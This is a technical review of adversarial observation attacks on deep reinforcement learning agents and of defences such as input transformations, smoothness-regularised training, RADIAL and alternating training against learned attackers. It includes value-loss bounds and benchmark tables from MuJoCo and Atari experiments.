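# Input transformations and robust training as defences against adversarial observations in reinforcement learning

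## How altered observations mislead an agent and what bounds the loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At every step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number measuring how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, such as a game of Pong or one run of a simulated robot, and training adjusts the policy to make the return as high as possible.

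An attacker can make a good policy trained this way useless by changing its observations by an amount too small for a person to notice, even though the environment and the task stay the same. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial observations. Input transformation defends against them by processing each observation before it reaches the policy. Robust training instead changes how the policy learns, so that altered observations affect it less. A more recent approach tracks which true states are still possible and acts on the worst of them. The theory behind both input transformation and robust training rests on one inequality, which limits how much an attacker can reduce the policy's return.

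### The state-adversarial MDP

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $p(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of the next state, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $k$ steps away count for only $\gamma^k$ of its size. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in state $s$. Its value function is the discounted reward it can expect from a given state onwards:

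$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Experiments mostly report the plain return of an episode, while the theorems are about $V$.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this picture and named the result the state-adversarial MDP. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that replaces the state $s$ with a false observation $\nu(s)$. The policy acts on the false observation, and the environment then moves on from the true state. The attacker may not report just anything. The false observation has to come from a set $B(s)$ of neighbours of the true state, and in nearly all experiments this is the set of observations that differ from $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any single number:

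$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the set is often called the ε-ball.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a post and observes only its sideways offset from the post. It has a sensible policy of swerving right if the offset is positive and left if it is negative. The cart is 0.03 to the right, and an attacker can change the reported offset by up to 0.05. The attacker reports −0.02, which changes the observation but not the cart's actual position, so the cart swerves left and hits the post. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading and runs into a wall because the reading is slightly off. Such an error can occur without an attacker, so the model also covers worst-case sensor error.

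The size of a budget $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the observations. Many of the experiments use simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. There, Zhang and colleagues apply $\varepsilon$ to normalised observations, with values such as 0.05 for a two-legged walker and 0.075 for a one-legged hopper. For Atari games, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a common budget is 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

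Some related problems fall outside the model. An attacker who changes the friction of the floor or the mass of the robot alters the environment itself, which a separate literature on robust MDPs covers. The formal results also assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule based only on the current state. The ε-ball excludes changes to the content of a scene, and *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which keeps the same threat model, explicitly leaves out such semantic attacks.

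Experiments throughout this literature measure clean return, which the agent earns with no attacker present, and attacked return, which it earns with one. Attacked return depends on which attack the experimenters ran, so it is an optimistic estimate of how the agent would do against the strongest possible attacker.

### Why one wrong action can cost an episode

An agent's action determines which state comes next, and a bad enough state can make every later reward unreachable. An image classifier's mistake, by contrast, affects only the picture it mislabels.

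The appendix of the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an example with three states in a ring, where the agent can stay or move on at each step. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy without an attack moves on from state 1 and stays in the other two. It receives 1 at every step, so its value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from any starting state. Now suppose an attacker can report any of the three states to the agent. When the true state is 1, the attacker reports state 2, so the agent stays and receives nothing. When the true state is 2 or 3, the attacker reports state 1, so the agent moves on and again receives nothing. The policy's value drops from 100 to 0. A policy that ignores its observation and picks either action with equal probability has a value of 50 from every state, with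 or without the attack.

In the same example, always staying is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 under attack but 0 from state 1, while the coin flip is worth 50 everywhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that no policy based on the current observation alone does at least as well as both of these from every starting state, so a single best policy under attack does not always exist. The literature review in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) still lists this among the field's basic findings.

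Altered observations can mislead an agent because neural networks misread slightly altered images, or because the policy itself has a weakness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a gridworld agent that has no network and looks up its action in an exact table. Without an attacker, the agent walks straight to its target. An attacker who may shift its reported position by one cell up, down, left or right can steer it into a trap repeatedly, and it never reaches the target. Because this weakness is in the policy, a smoother network would not remove it.

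Planning ahead also helps the attacker. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls an attack myopic if it is meant only to spoil the current action. A stronger attacker may let the agent take a harmless-looking step that leads towards a trap.

### The standard attacks

The first demonstrations date from 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked trained Atari agents with the fast gradient sign method, which comes from image classification and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that most undermines the policy's preferred action. The attack made a Pong agent miss the ball. In many cases, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more, although the altered frames were identical to the originals once converted to 8-bit images. Perturbations computed on one policy often worked on another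 trained for the same game, so the attacker did not always need access to the target. A few months later, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found such perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than random noise.

Later work has settled on a handful of attacks, listed here from the weakest to the strongest as researchers usually rank them.

- Random noise draws the false observation uniformly from the ε-ball. It requires no knowledge of the agent.
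- Action Diff, also known as MAD or MaxDiff, looks for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most: $\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}))$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. It requires the policy only, and it takes no account of whether the new action does any harm.
- Min Q looks for the observation that triggers the worst action: $\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the action value, the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in the true state $s$ and then follows its policy. The attack uses the agent's own estimate of $Q$, and a poor estimate points it in the wrong direction.
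- Robust Sarsa, or RS, fixes that dependence. The attacker first watches the agent play and fits a fresh estimate of $Q$, with a penalty that stops the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly. The attack then proceeds as in Min Q.
- PA-AD, short for Policy Adversarial Actor Director, learns by reinforcement learning how to do the most damage over the whole episode.

Action Diff, Min Q and RS all search the ε-ball with projected gradient descent or a similar method, which takes small gradient steps and projects each result back into the ball. All three are also somewhat myopic. Even $Q$, which includes future rewards, is calculated as if the attack would stop after the current step.

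PA-AD builds on an observation in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and the environment together form an ordinary MDP for the attacker, whose action is the false observation and whose reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Ordinary MDPs have optimal policies under mild conditions, so an optimal attack policy exists, and the attacker can use reinforcement learning to search for it. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with an attack now known as SA-RL. It made simulated robots run backwards and collect large negative returns, whereas earlier attacks had made them stall.

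SA-RL is limited by the size of its search space. In Huang and colleagues' Atari set-up, an observation is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so the attacker has to learn to output 28,224 numbers. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, divides the task between two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides only which way to push the agent's behaviour, which in Atari means choosing one of at most 18 actions. An "actor" then uses optimisation, with no learning, to find the observation in the ε-ball that pushes hardest in that direction. They prove that an optimal director yields an optimal attacker. Against a Pong agent that normally wins 21–0, PA-AD with a budget of 0.0002 produced a 0–21 loss, while random noise of the same size left the score at 21–0.

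Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, state the ranking in the order above. Their results for undefended agents, trained with the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, bear it out only roughly:

| Mean return | Ant (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean) | 6,859 | 3,476 | 6,242 |
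| Random noise | 5,637 | 2,967 | 6,067 |
| Action Diff | 454 | 1,570 | 3,700 |
| Min Q | 370 | 1,557 | 3,524 |
| Robust Sarsa | 463 | 1,098 | 3,854 |
| PA-AD | −962 | 1,028 | 1,782 |

RS did less damage than Min Q on both Ant (a four-legged robot) and Walker2d. The largest increase in damage in the table is from random noise to any attack that uses the policy, so random noise alone is a weak test of a defence.

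The effort spent on tuning an attack seems able to matter as much as the choice of attack, which makes their ranking even less certain. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran 2,328 differently configured attackers against each of their robustly trained agents in each environment: 1,296 of PA-AD, 600 of SA-RL and 432 of RS. On the HalfCheetah robot, RS did the most damage to six of the eight agents, though often by a small margin. This does not contradict the results in the table, because the agents there had no defences.

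### From changed actions to lost value

An agent that sees an altered observation $\nu(s)$ instead of the true state $s$ behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy, $\pi'(\cdot|s) = \pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. The loss from the best attack is therefore how much worse $\pi'$ can be than $\pi$, a question Achiam and colleagues had already answered in 2017 in work on constrained policy optimisation.

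The answer depends on how different the two policies' actions are. The total variation distance between two distributions, $D_{TV}$, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let $\delta$ be the largest such distance the attacker can create anywhere:

$$\delta = \max_{s}\, \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

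Write $R_{max}$ for the largest absolute reward. The attacker causes two kinds of loss. The agent takes worse actions in the states it would have visited anyway, which costs at most $2R_{max}\delta$ per step, or $2R_{max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$ once discounted and summed over the episode. The changed actions also carry the agent into states it would otherwise have avoided, and this drift costs at most $2\gamma R_{max}\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The two add up neatly:

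$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy under attack. The drift term is the mathematical form of the point about episodes and images. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99 times the size of the other one.

Zhang and colleagues published this bound in 2020 with a slightly different constant, $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]R_{max}$. Andam and colleagues report that this constant is incorrect and give the one above. The error is in the original proof, where the first of the two losses lacks its factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The correction hardly matters in practice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it raises the multiplier from 19,802 to 20,000. Andam and colleagues also replace the maximum over all states with an average over the states the agent visits, which is closer to what a training run can measure.

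The coin-flipping policy from the three-state example has $\delta = 0$, and it loses nothing under attack. Smoothness regularisation, a form of robust training, is meant to keep $\delta$ small by penalising the policy for acting differently on nearby observations.

### From altered observations to changed actions

Input transformations come in one step earlier, where the observation turns into an action. Tung Luu's group derived the relevant bound in two papers in 2024, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, and the paper by Luu, Kang and colleagues. Both assume that the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(x)$, where $x$ is whatever input the network receives, and with a spread that does not depend on the input. For simplicity, take the same standard deviation $\sigma$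 in every action dimension. They also assume that the network is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that moving the input by some distance moves the mean action by at most $L$ times that distance. The derivation for two inputs $x$ and $y$ is short:

1. Pinsker's inequality gives $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}}$.
2. For two Gaussians with the same spread, $D_{KL} = \|\mu(x)-\mu(y)\|^2 / (2\sigma^2)$.
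3. By the Lipschitz assumption this is at most $L^2\|x-y\|^2 / (2\sigma^2)$.
4. Therefore $D_{TV} \le L\|x-y\| / (2\sigma)$.

Now let $T$ be the transformation applied to clean observations and $T'$ the one applied when the attacker is present. They are often the same. Putting $x = T(s)$ and $y = T'(\hat{s})$ into the earlier bound gives

$$V^{\pi\circ T}(s) - V^{\pi\circ T'\circ\nu}(s) \;\le\; \frac{R_{max}\,L}{\sigma(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s}\,\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \|T(s) - T'(\hat{s})\|_2$$

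The published constants differ from this one because, at step 3, both papers square the distance but not the Lipschitz constant. Their final bound therefore contains $\sqrt{L}$ instead of the correct $L$. For a policy with $L = 4$, the published bound is half of what the argument supports. For $L$ below 1, the published bound is larger than necessary but still valid. The form of the inequality and the design principles that the papers draw from it still hold.

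Both papers also describe the constant as independent of the policy, which can't be right as stated, because $L$ and $\sigma$ are properties of the policy and smoothness regularisation is meant to reduce $L$. When $L is written explicitly, the right-hand side is the product of the policy's sensitivity and the distance between the inputs it receives. Robust training aims to reduce the sensitivity, while a transformation aims to reduce the distance, either by coarsening clean and altered observations until they mostly coincide, as quantisation does, or by leaving clean observations unchanged and reconstructing them from the altered ones.

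In a corridor, the cart steers back to the centre line with an action equal to 4 times its observed offset. Its gain is 4, so $L = 4$. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can shift the action by up to $4 \times 0.05 = 0.20$. Halving the gain reduces this shift to 0.10. Keeping the gain but adding a denoiser that leaves an error of at most 0.02 reduces it to 0.08. Doing both reduces it to $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$, a fifth of the original, which is the basic argument for combining the two kinds of defence. However, with a gain of 2 the cart also responds half as strongly when it really is off centre, and a denoiser may introduce errors when nobody is attacking.

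### How far the bounds can be trusted

The inequality is a very weak guarantee. Every value lies between $-R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, so an attacker can reduce the value by at most $2R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The bound on lost value improves on that trivial ceiling only if $\delta$ is below $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at the usual discount of 0.99. For the corridor cart with $\sigma = 1$, step 4 gives a $\delta$ of at most 0.10 without a defence and at most 0.02 with both defences. Even with both defences, the bound is $400R_{max}$, which is twice the ceiling of $200R_{max}$. In the three-state example, the bound for the best policy is 20,000 and the actual loss is 100.

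The bound for transformations gets worse as observations gain dimensions. It uses straight-line distance, but the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each number separately, so the distance can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for an observation with $d$ numbers. For Ant, with 111 numbers and a budget of 0.15, that is about 1.58.

The inequality is therefore more useful as a guide to what to reduce than as a guarantee about returns. Some evidence supports using it this way. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues measured the distance between clean and altered observations after quantisation and the return lost to the attack, and found a high rank correlation between the two. A rank correlation supports the direction of the bound but is not evidence about the size of its constant.

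The assumptions fit real agents imperfectly. The Soft Actor-Critic agents in the two Luu papers use a Gaussian whose spread varies with the observation, so an altered observation can change the spread as well as the mean, and step 2 leaves out the change in spread. Policies with no randomness are a harder case. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the constant grows without limit. For an agent that always picks its top-scoring action, as in most Atari work, $D_{TV}$ is 1 if the attacker has changed the action and 0 otherwise.

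The left-hand side of the transformation bound deserves the closest look. It starts from $V^{\pi\circ T}$, the clean value of the agent that already has the transformation in place. Measured against the original agent, the total loss has two parts:

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\pi\circ T'\circ\nu} = \big(V^{\pi} - V^{\pi\circ T}\big) + \big(V^{\pi\circ T} - V^{\pi\circ T'\circ\nu}\big)$$

The inequality limits only the second bracket. A transformation that mapped every observation to the same number would bring the right-hand side to zero and make the agent perfectly robust, but the agent could no longer tell observations apart. Both Luu papers acknowledge that the clean value may change and argue that it stays close to the original so long as the transformation keeps the essential information. The bound does not show whether a transformation keeps that information, so experiments have to compare the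 clean return of the transformed agent with that of the original.

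## The case for training the policy to withstand perturbations

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness depends on long-term reward as well as on steady reactions. Its example is an agent that has to cross a deep valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. With clear vision the agent should take the narrow bridge, but in fog it should take the wide one, because once it misjudges its position on the narrow bridge, it is too late to plan.

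The main argument for changing the policy itself is that an agent can learn to avoid risky routes only if its training includes the consequences of misreading an observation. A filter in front of a finished policy may remove some of the perturbation, but the policy was trained on clean observations and will still choose a route, such as a narrow bridge, where a misreading is dangerous. The gridworld agent with an exact lookup table, which an attacker could steer into a trap, needs the same kind of training.

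However, many robust training methods make the policy steadier on the route it already prefers rather than teaching it to choose a different one. This is useful, but a good filter does roughly the same thing.

### Training on altered frames

The oldest approach keeps the learning algorithm and changes its data. A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns the action value $Q(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest value. Training minimises the squared gap between the network's estimate and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state:

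$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

Adversarial training keeps a loss of this kind but puts altered observations in place of some of the recorded ones.

Kos and Song trained a policy on perturbed observations in Pong in 2017, using the fast gradient sign method to generate the perturbations. In the same year, Behzadan and Munir extended the approach to several Atari games in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. They periodically added altered states to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN learns. According to Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Behzadan and Munir chose the alterations that maximised the gap in the loss. Pattanaik and colleagues (2018), in *Robust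 Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used several gradient steps per attack to make the worst action more likely.

The gains were small. Behzadan and Munir raised a Pong agent's return under attack from −21 to −5, where 21 is a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, attacking half the frames during training, and then tested the agents with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The Pong agent's return without an attack fell to 10.1, and it still lost every point under attack. In BankHeist, the adversarially trained agent scored 9.4 under attack, compared with 56.4 for an agent with no defence.

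Simulated robots did even worse. They were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. An ordinary PPO agent earned a reward of 3,168 on Hopper without an attack. When half the training steps were under attack, it earned 174, and when all of them were, it earned 6.

This is partly because a reinforcement learning agent has no labels. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after an attacker has altered it, so a classifier can learn from every altered picture. An agent has to learn which actions are good from the rewards it earns, and under constant attack it may never reach the states that give reward. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adds that some attacks make a task impossible even for the best policy adapted to them, leaving the agent nothing to learn.

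The 2020 comparison also put adversarial training at a disadvantage. PPO does not learn $Q$, so the training attack searched for the false observation $\hat{s}$ with the lowest state value $V(\hat{s})$. Zhang and colleagues explain in the same paper that this is a poor target because $V(\hat{s})$ is the value of actually being in $\hat{s}$, whereas the attacker needs the value of acting on $\hat{s}$ while in $s$. The collapse on Hopper is therefore much stronger evidence against heavy training with a poorly chosen attack objective than against training on altered observations in general.

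### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues proposed to leave the training episodes clean and add a penalty to the loss. The penalty comes from the bound on lost value, in which the damage depends on how far an attacker can move the policy's action distribution. For a PPO agent that draws its action from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the method, SA-PPO, minimises

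$$\mathcal{L}_{PPO} + \frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

The second term is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that an attacker can cause in each visited state, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. For the corridor cart with a gain of 4, a budget of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can shift the mean action by 0.20, so a visited state contributes $0.20^2/2 = 0.02$ before weighting. Halving the gain cuts this to 0.005.

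A plain gradient search for the worst $\hat{s}$ never moves if it starts at the true observation, $\hat{s} = s$, because the penalty there is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. One solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the search steps. The other is convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear units with linear bounds to calculate an upper bound on the penalty over the whole ε-ball. Lowering this upper bound limits how large the penalty can be.

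A DQN always picks its top-scoring action, so small shifts in its scores matter only if they change the ranking. SA-DQN therefore uses a different penalty. If $a^*$ is the top action on the clean observation and $c$ is a small positive constant, the penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

The inner part is positive if another action would rank above $a^*$ under some permitted observation. Once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ everywhere in the ball, widening the lead further does not reduce the penalty.

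Both methods did far better than training on altered frames. The attacked column gives the lowest return over five attacks, the strongest of which used the Robust Sarsa estimate of $Q$:

| PPO agents, mean return | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Clean, SA-PPO (SGLD) | Attacked, SA-PPO (SGLD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (ε = 0.075) | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
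| Humanoid (ε = 0.075) | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

On Humanoid, the penalty even raised the clean return by a quarter, perhaps because a smoother policy is easier to learn when each observation has 376 numbers. In Pong, SA-DQN with convex relaxation kept a perfect score at a budget of 1/255, and extending the attack from 10 to 50 steps made no difference. In the road-crossing game Freeway, however, the method lowered the clean score from 34 to 30.

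### Combining altered observations with smoothness

A recent result suggests that researchers gave up on altered training data too early. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four agents that share one policy on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent sees only a 5-by-5 window around itself and has to reach its own goal without blocking the others, so one misled agent can jam the whole team.

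Ahmed's first recipe, Adv-PPO, replaces about 30% of the observations in each training batch with altered ones. It also adds two smoothness penalties to PPO's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PPO}(\tilde{o}) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o+u))\big] + \kappa \max_{\delta} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{o}$ is the partly altered batch, $u$ is random noise and $\delta$ is the worst change within the budget. The weight $\kappa$ stays at zero for the first 5% of training and rises over the next 15%, so the agents can learn the task first.

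Ahmed calculates the training attacks against a frozen copy of the undefended policy. In early trials, the attacks were recalculated as the policy changed, and within a few iterations the policy became almost deterministic and stopped exploring. Ahmed also keeps the version of the policy that scores best under attack, rather than the usual choice of the version with the best clean reward.

The second recipe fine-tunes the result with a loss called MACER, which draws on randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to an observation many times, and $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies on which the policy picks its most common action. An agent that decided by such a vote would provably keep its action under any change to the observation shorter than the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.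 With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.13. MACER raises this radius towards a target. The deployed agents do not vote, so the radius serves only as a training signal.

Across 21 attack settings, the undefended team's worst success rate was 2.5%. Adv-PPO raised the worst rate to 59.2%, and the second recipe raised it to 77.5%, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. Clean success stayed within one percentage point of the original 95.8%. However, when Ahmed applied MACER afterwards to recorded episodes instead of the agents' current ones, the certified radius grew but clean success dropped to 57.5%.

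The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from these figures. The 2.5% was measured against a single-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20. Against ten-step PGD with five random starts and the same budget, the undefended team succeeded 72.5% of the time, Adv-PPO 79.2% and the full recipe 82.5%. The three policies rank the same in both tests, but the full recipe's gain over no defence falls from 75 percentage points to 10. A ten-step search should do at least as much damage as a single step, so either the search worked badly on these observations, which consist of zeros and ones before the attack, or changing an agent's action is a poor proxy for jamming the team.

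### What a smoothness penalty leaves out

The SA-PPO penalty includes neither rewards nor transition probabilities, so it penalises a given change of action equally in an open field and at the edge of a cliff, although only at the cliff can the change end the episode. The penalty also does not indicate which bridge the agent should take.

Nakanishi and colleagues found a clear case of this weakness on Walker2d. A PPO agent trained with the smoothness penalty had a clean return of 4,323 and still earned at least 4,097 under random noise, Action Diff, PGD and Robust Sarsa. Its return fell to 293 under SA-RL and 281 under PA-AD, two attacks that plan over the whole episode, when the attackers were trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). When the attackers were trained with PPO, the agent's returns were 4,101 and 3,967, so testing with a learned attacker can still fail to reveal this kind of weakness.

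### RADIAL and interval bounds

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, a method that makes the penalty depend on how much worse a changed action would be. RADIAL calculates upper and lower limits on the network's outputs over the entire ε-ball and penalises the policy where a bad action's output could exceed a good one's.

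The limits come from interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, 2x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 1-x)$. It scores two actions, $Q(\text{right}) = h_1 + h_2$ and $Q(\text{left}) = 2h_2$. At $x = 0.5$, right scores 1.5 and left scores 1.0, so the agent goes right. With a budget of 0.05, the calculation runs as follows:

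1. The input lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. Since $h_1$ rises with $x$, it lies between 0.90 and 1.10. Since $h_2$ falls as $x$ rises, its lowest value comes from the highest input, and it lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
3. Adding the lowest values and then the highest values puts $Q(\text{right})$ between 1.35 and 1.65. Doubling $h_2$ puts $Q(\text{left})$ between 0.90 and 1.10.

The lowest possible score for right is above the highest possible score for left, so no attack within the budget can change the action.

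With a budget of 0.12, the same steps give a score between 1.14 and 1.86 for going right and between 0.76 and 1.24 for going left. These ranges overlap, so the method can no longer guarantee the action. Yet the agent would still go right on every permitted input, because the true difference between the scores is $3x - 1$, which is at least 0.14. The method combined the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x = 0.38$, with the lowest $h_2$, which requires $x = 0.62$, but $x$ cannot take both values at once. In this network the guarantee fails from a budget of 0.10, while the action cannot change until the budget reaches about 0.167. Larger budgets and extra layers both widen the gap between the computed bounds and the true values.

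For a DQN that took action $a$, the RADIAL penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y Q_{diff}(s,y)\cdot \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y,\varepsilon) - \underline{Q}(s,a,\varepsilon) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_{diff}(s,y)\big)\right]$$

where $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are the upper and lower limits and $Q_{diff}(s,y) = \max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$ is how much worse action $y$ is than $a$. The total loss is a weighted average of this penalty and the ordinary loss. In the example, $Q_{diff}$ is 0.5. At a budget of 0.05 the penalty is exactly zero, and at 0.12 it is $0.5 \times (1.24 - 1.14 + 0.25) = 0.175$. If two actions are almost equally good, $Q_{diff}$ is close to zero and confusing them costs almost nothing.

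This version needs a finite list of actions. For robots with continuous actions, Oikarinen and colleagues use the interval bounds to calculate an upper limit on the PPO loss, then train the policy to minimise that limit. In effect, this raises the lowest probability to which an attacker can push good actions and reduces the highest probability to which an attacker can push bad ones.

Loose bounds did less harm in practice than the example might suggest. All the defended agents in the table below trained with a budget of 1/255, and RADIAL still helped at five times that budget. A3C, the second algorithm in the table, learns a policy network directly.

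| RoadRunner, mean return | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| A3C, no defence | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

Training with the bounds also tends to tighten them, because the penalty favours networks with narrow output ranges. Oikarinen and colleagues note that tighter verification methods could replace interval arithmetic but would require more computation. Ahmed judged interval bounds too loose for the path-finding network and chose MACER instead.

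RADIAL's robustness also carried over to levels the agent had not seen. In Fruitbot, a game from the ProcGen benchmark with computer-generated levels, a RADIAL agent trained on 200 levels scored 25.8 on the full range of levels at a budget of 5/255, while an ordinary PPO agent scored 8.5. The loss in clean performance varied by game. In Jumper, the clean score on the training levels fell from 8.69 to 6.59.

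RADIAL addresses only part of the objection about dynamics. Its weights use $Q$, which includes future reward, so an error at the edge of a cliff gets more weight than one in a field. But this is the clean $Q$, calculated as if nobody will attack after the current step, so an agent that relies on it may still prefer the narrow bridge.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Zhang and colleagues brought planning into the defence in 2021 with Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries, or ATLA. It uses the SA-RL attack during training and aims at the policy with the best return under the worst attacker:

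$$\max_\pi \min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

In practice, the attacker and the agent take turns training. The attacker trains against a fixed policy, and the agent then learns to earn reward despite a fixed attacker. Pattanaik and colleagues had also trained agents against attacks, but those attacks followed a gradient at each step and were not learned over whole episodes.

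An ATLA agent can learn to use the wide bridge because the attacker soon learns to push it off the narrow one. The agent's return on the narrow bridge then collapses, and ordinary reinforcement learning shifts the agent to the wide one.

PA-ATLA replaces SA-RL with PA-AD, which copes better with large observations.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested these methods against eight attacks, four of them learned. The table gives each agent's lowest mean return across the eight attacks. The attack budgets are 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

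| Lowest attacked return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| PPO, smoothness penalty | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| PPO, ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PPO, PA-ATLA | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| PPO, WocaR | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC, no defence | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC, smoothness penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
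| SAC, alternating training | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| SAC, VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| SAC, VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

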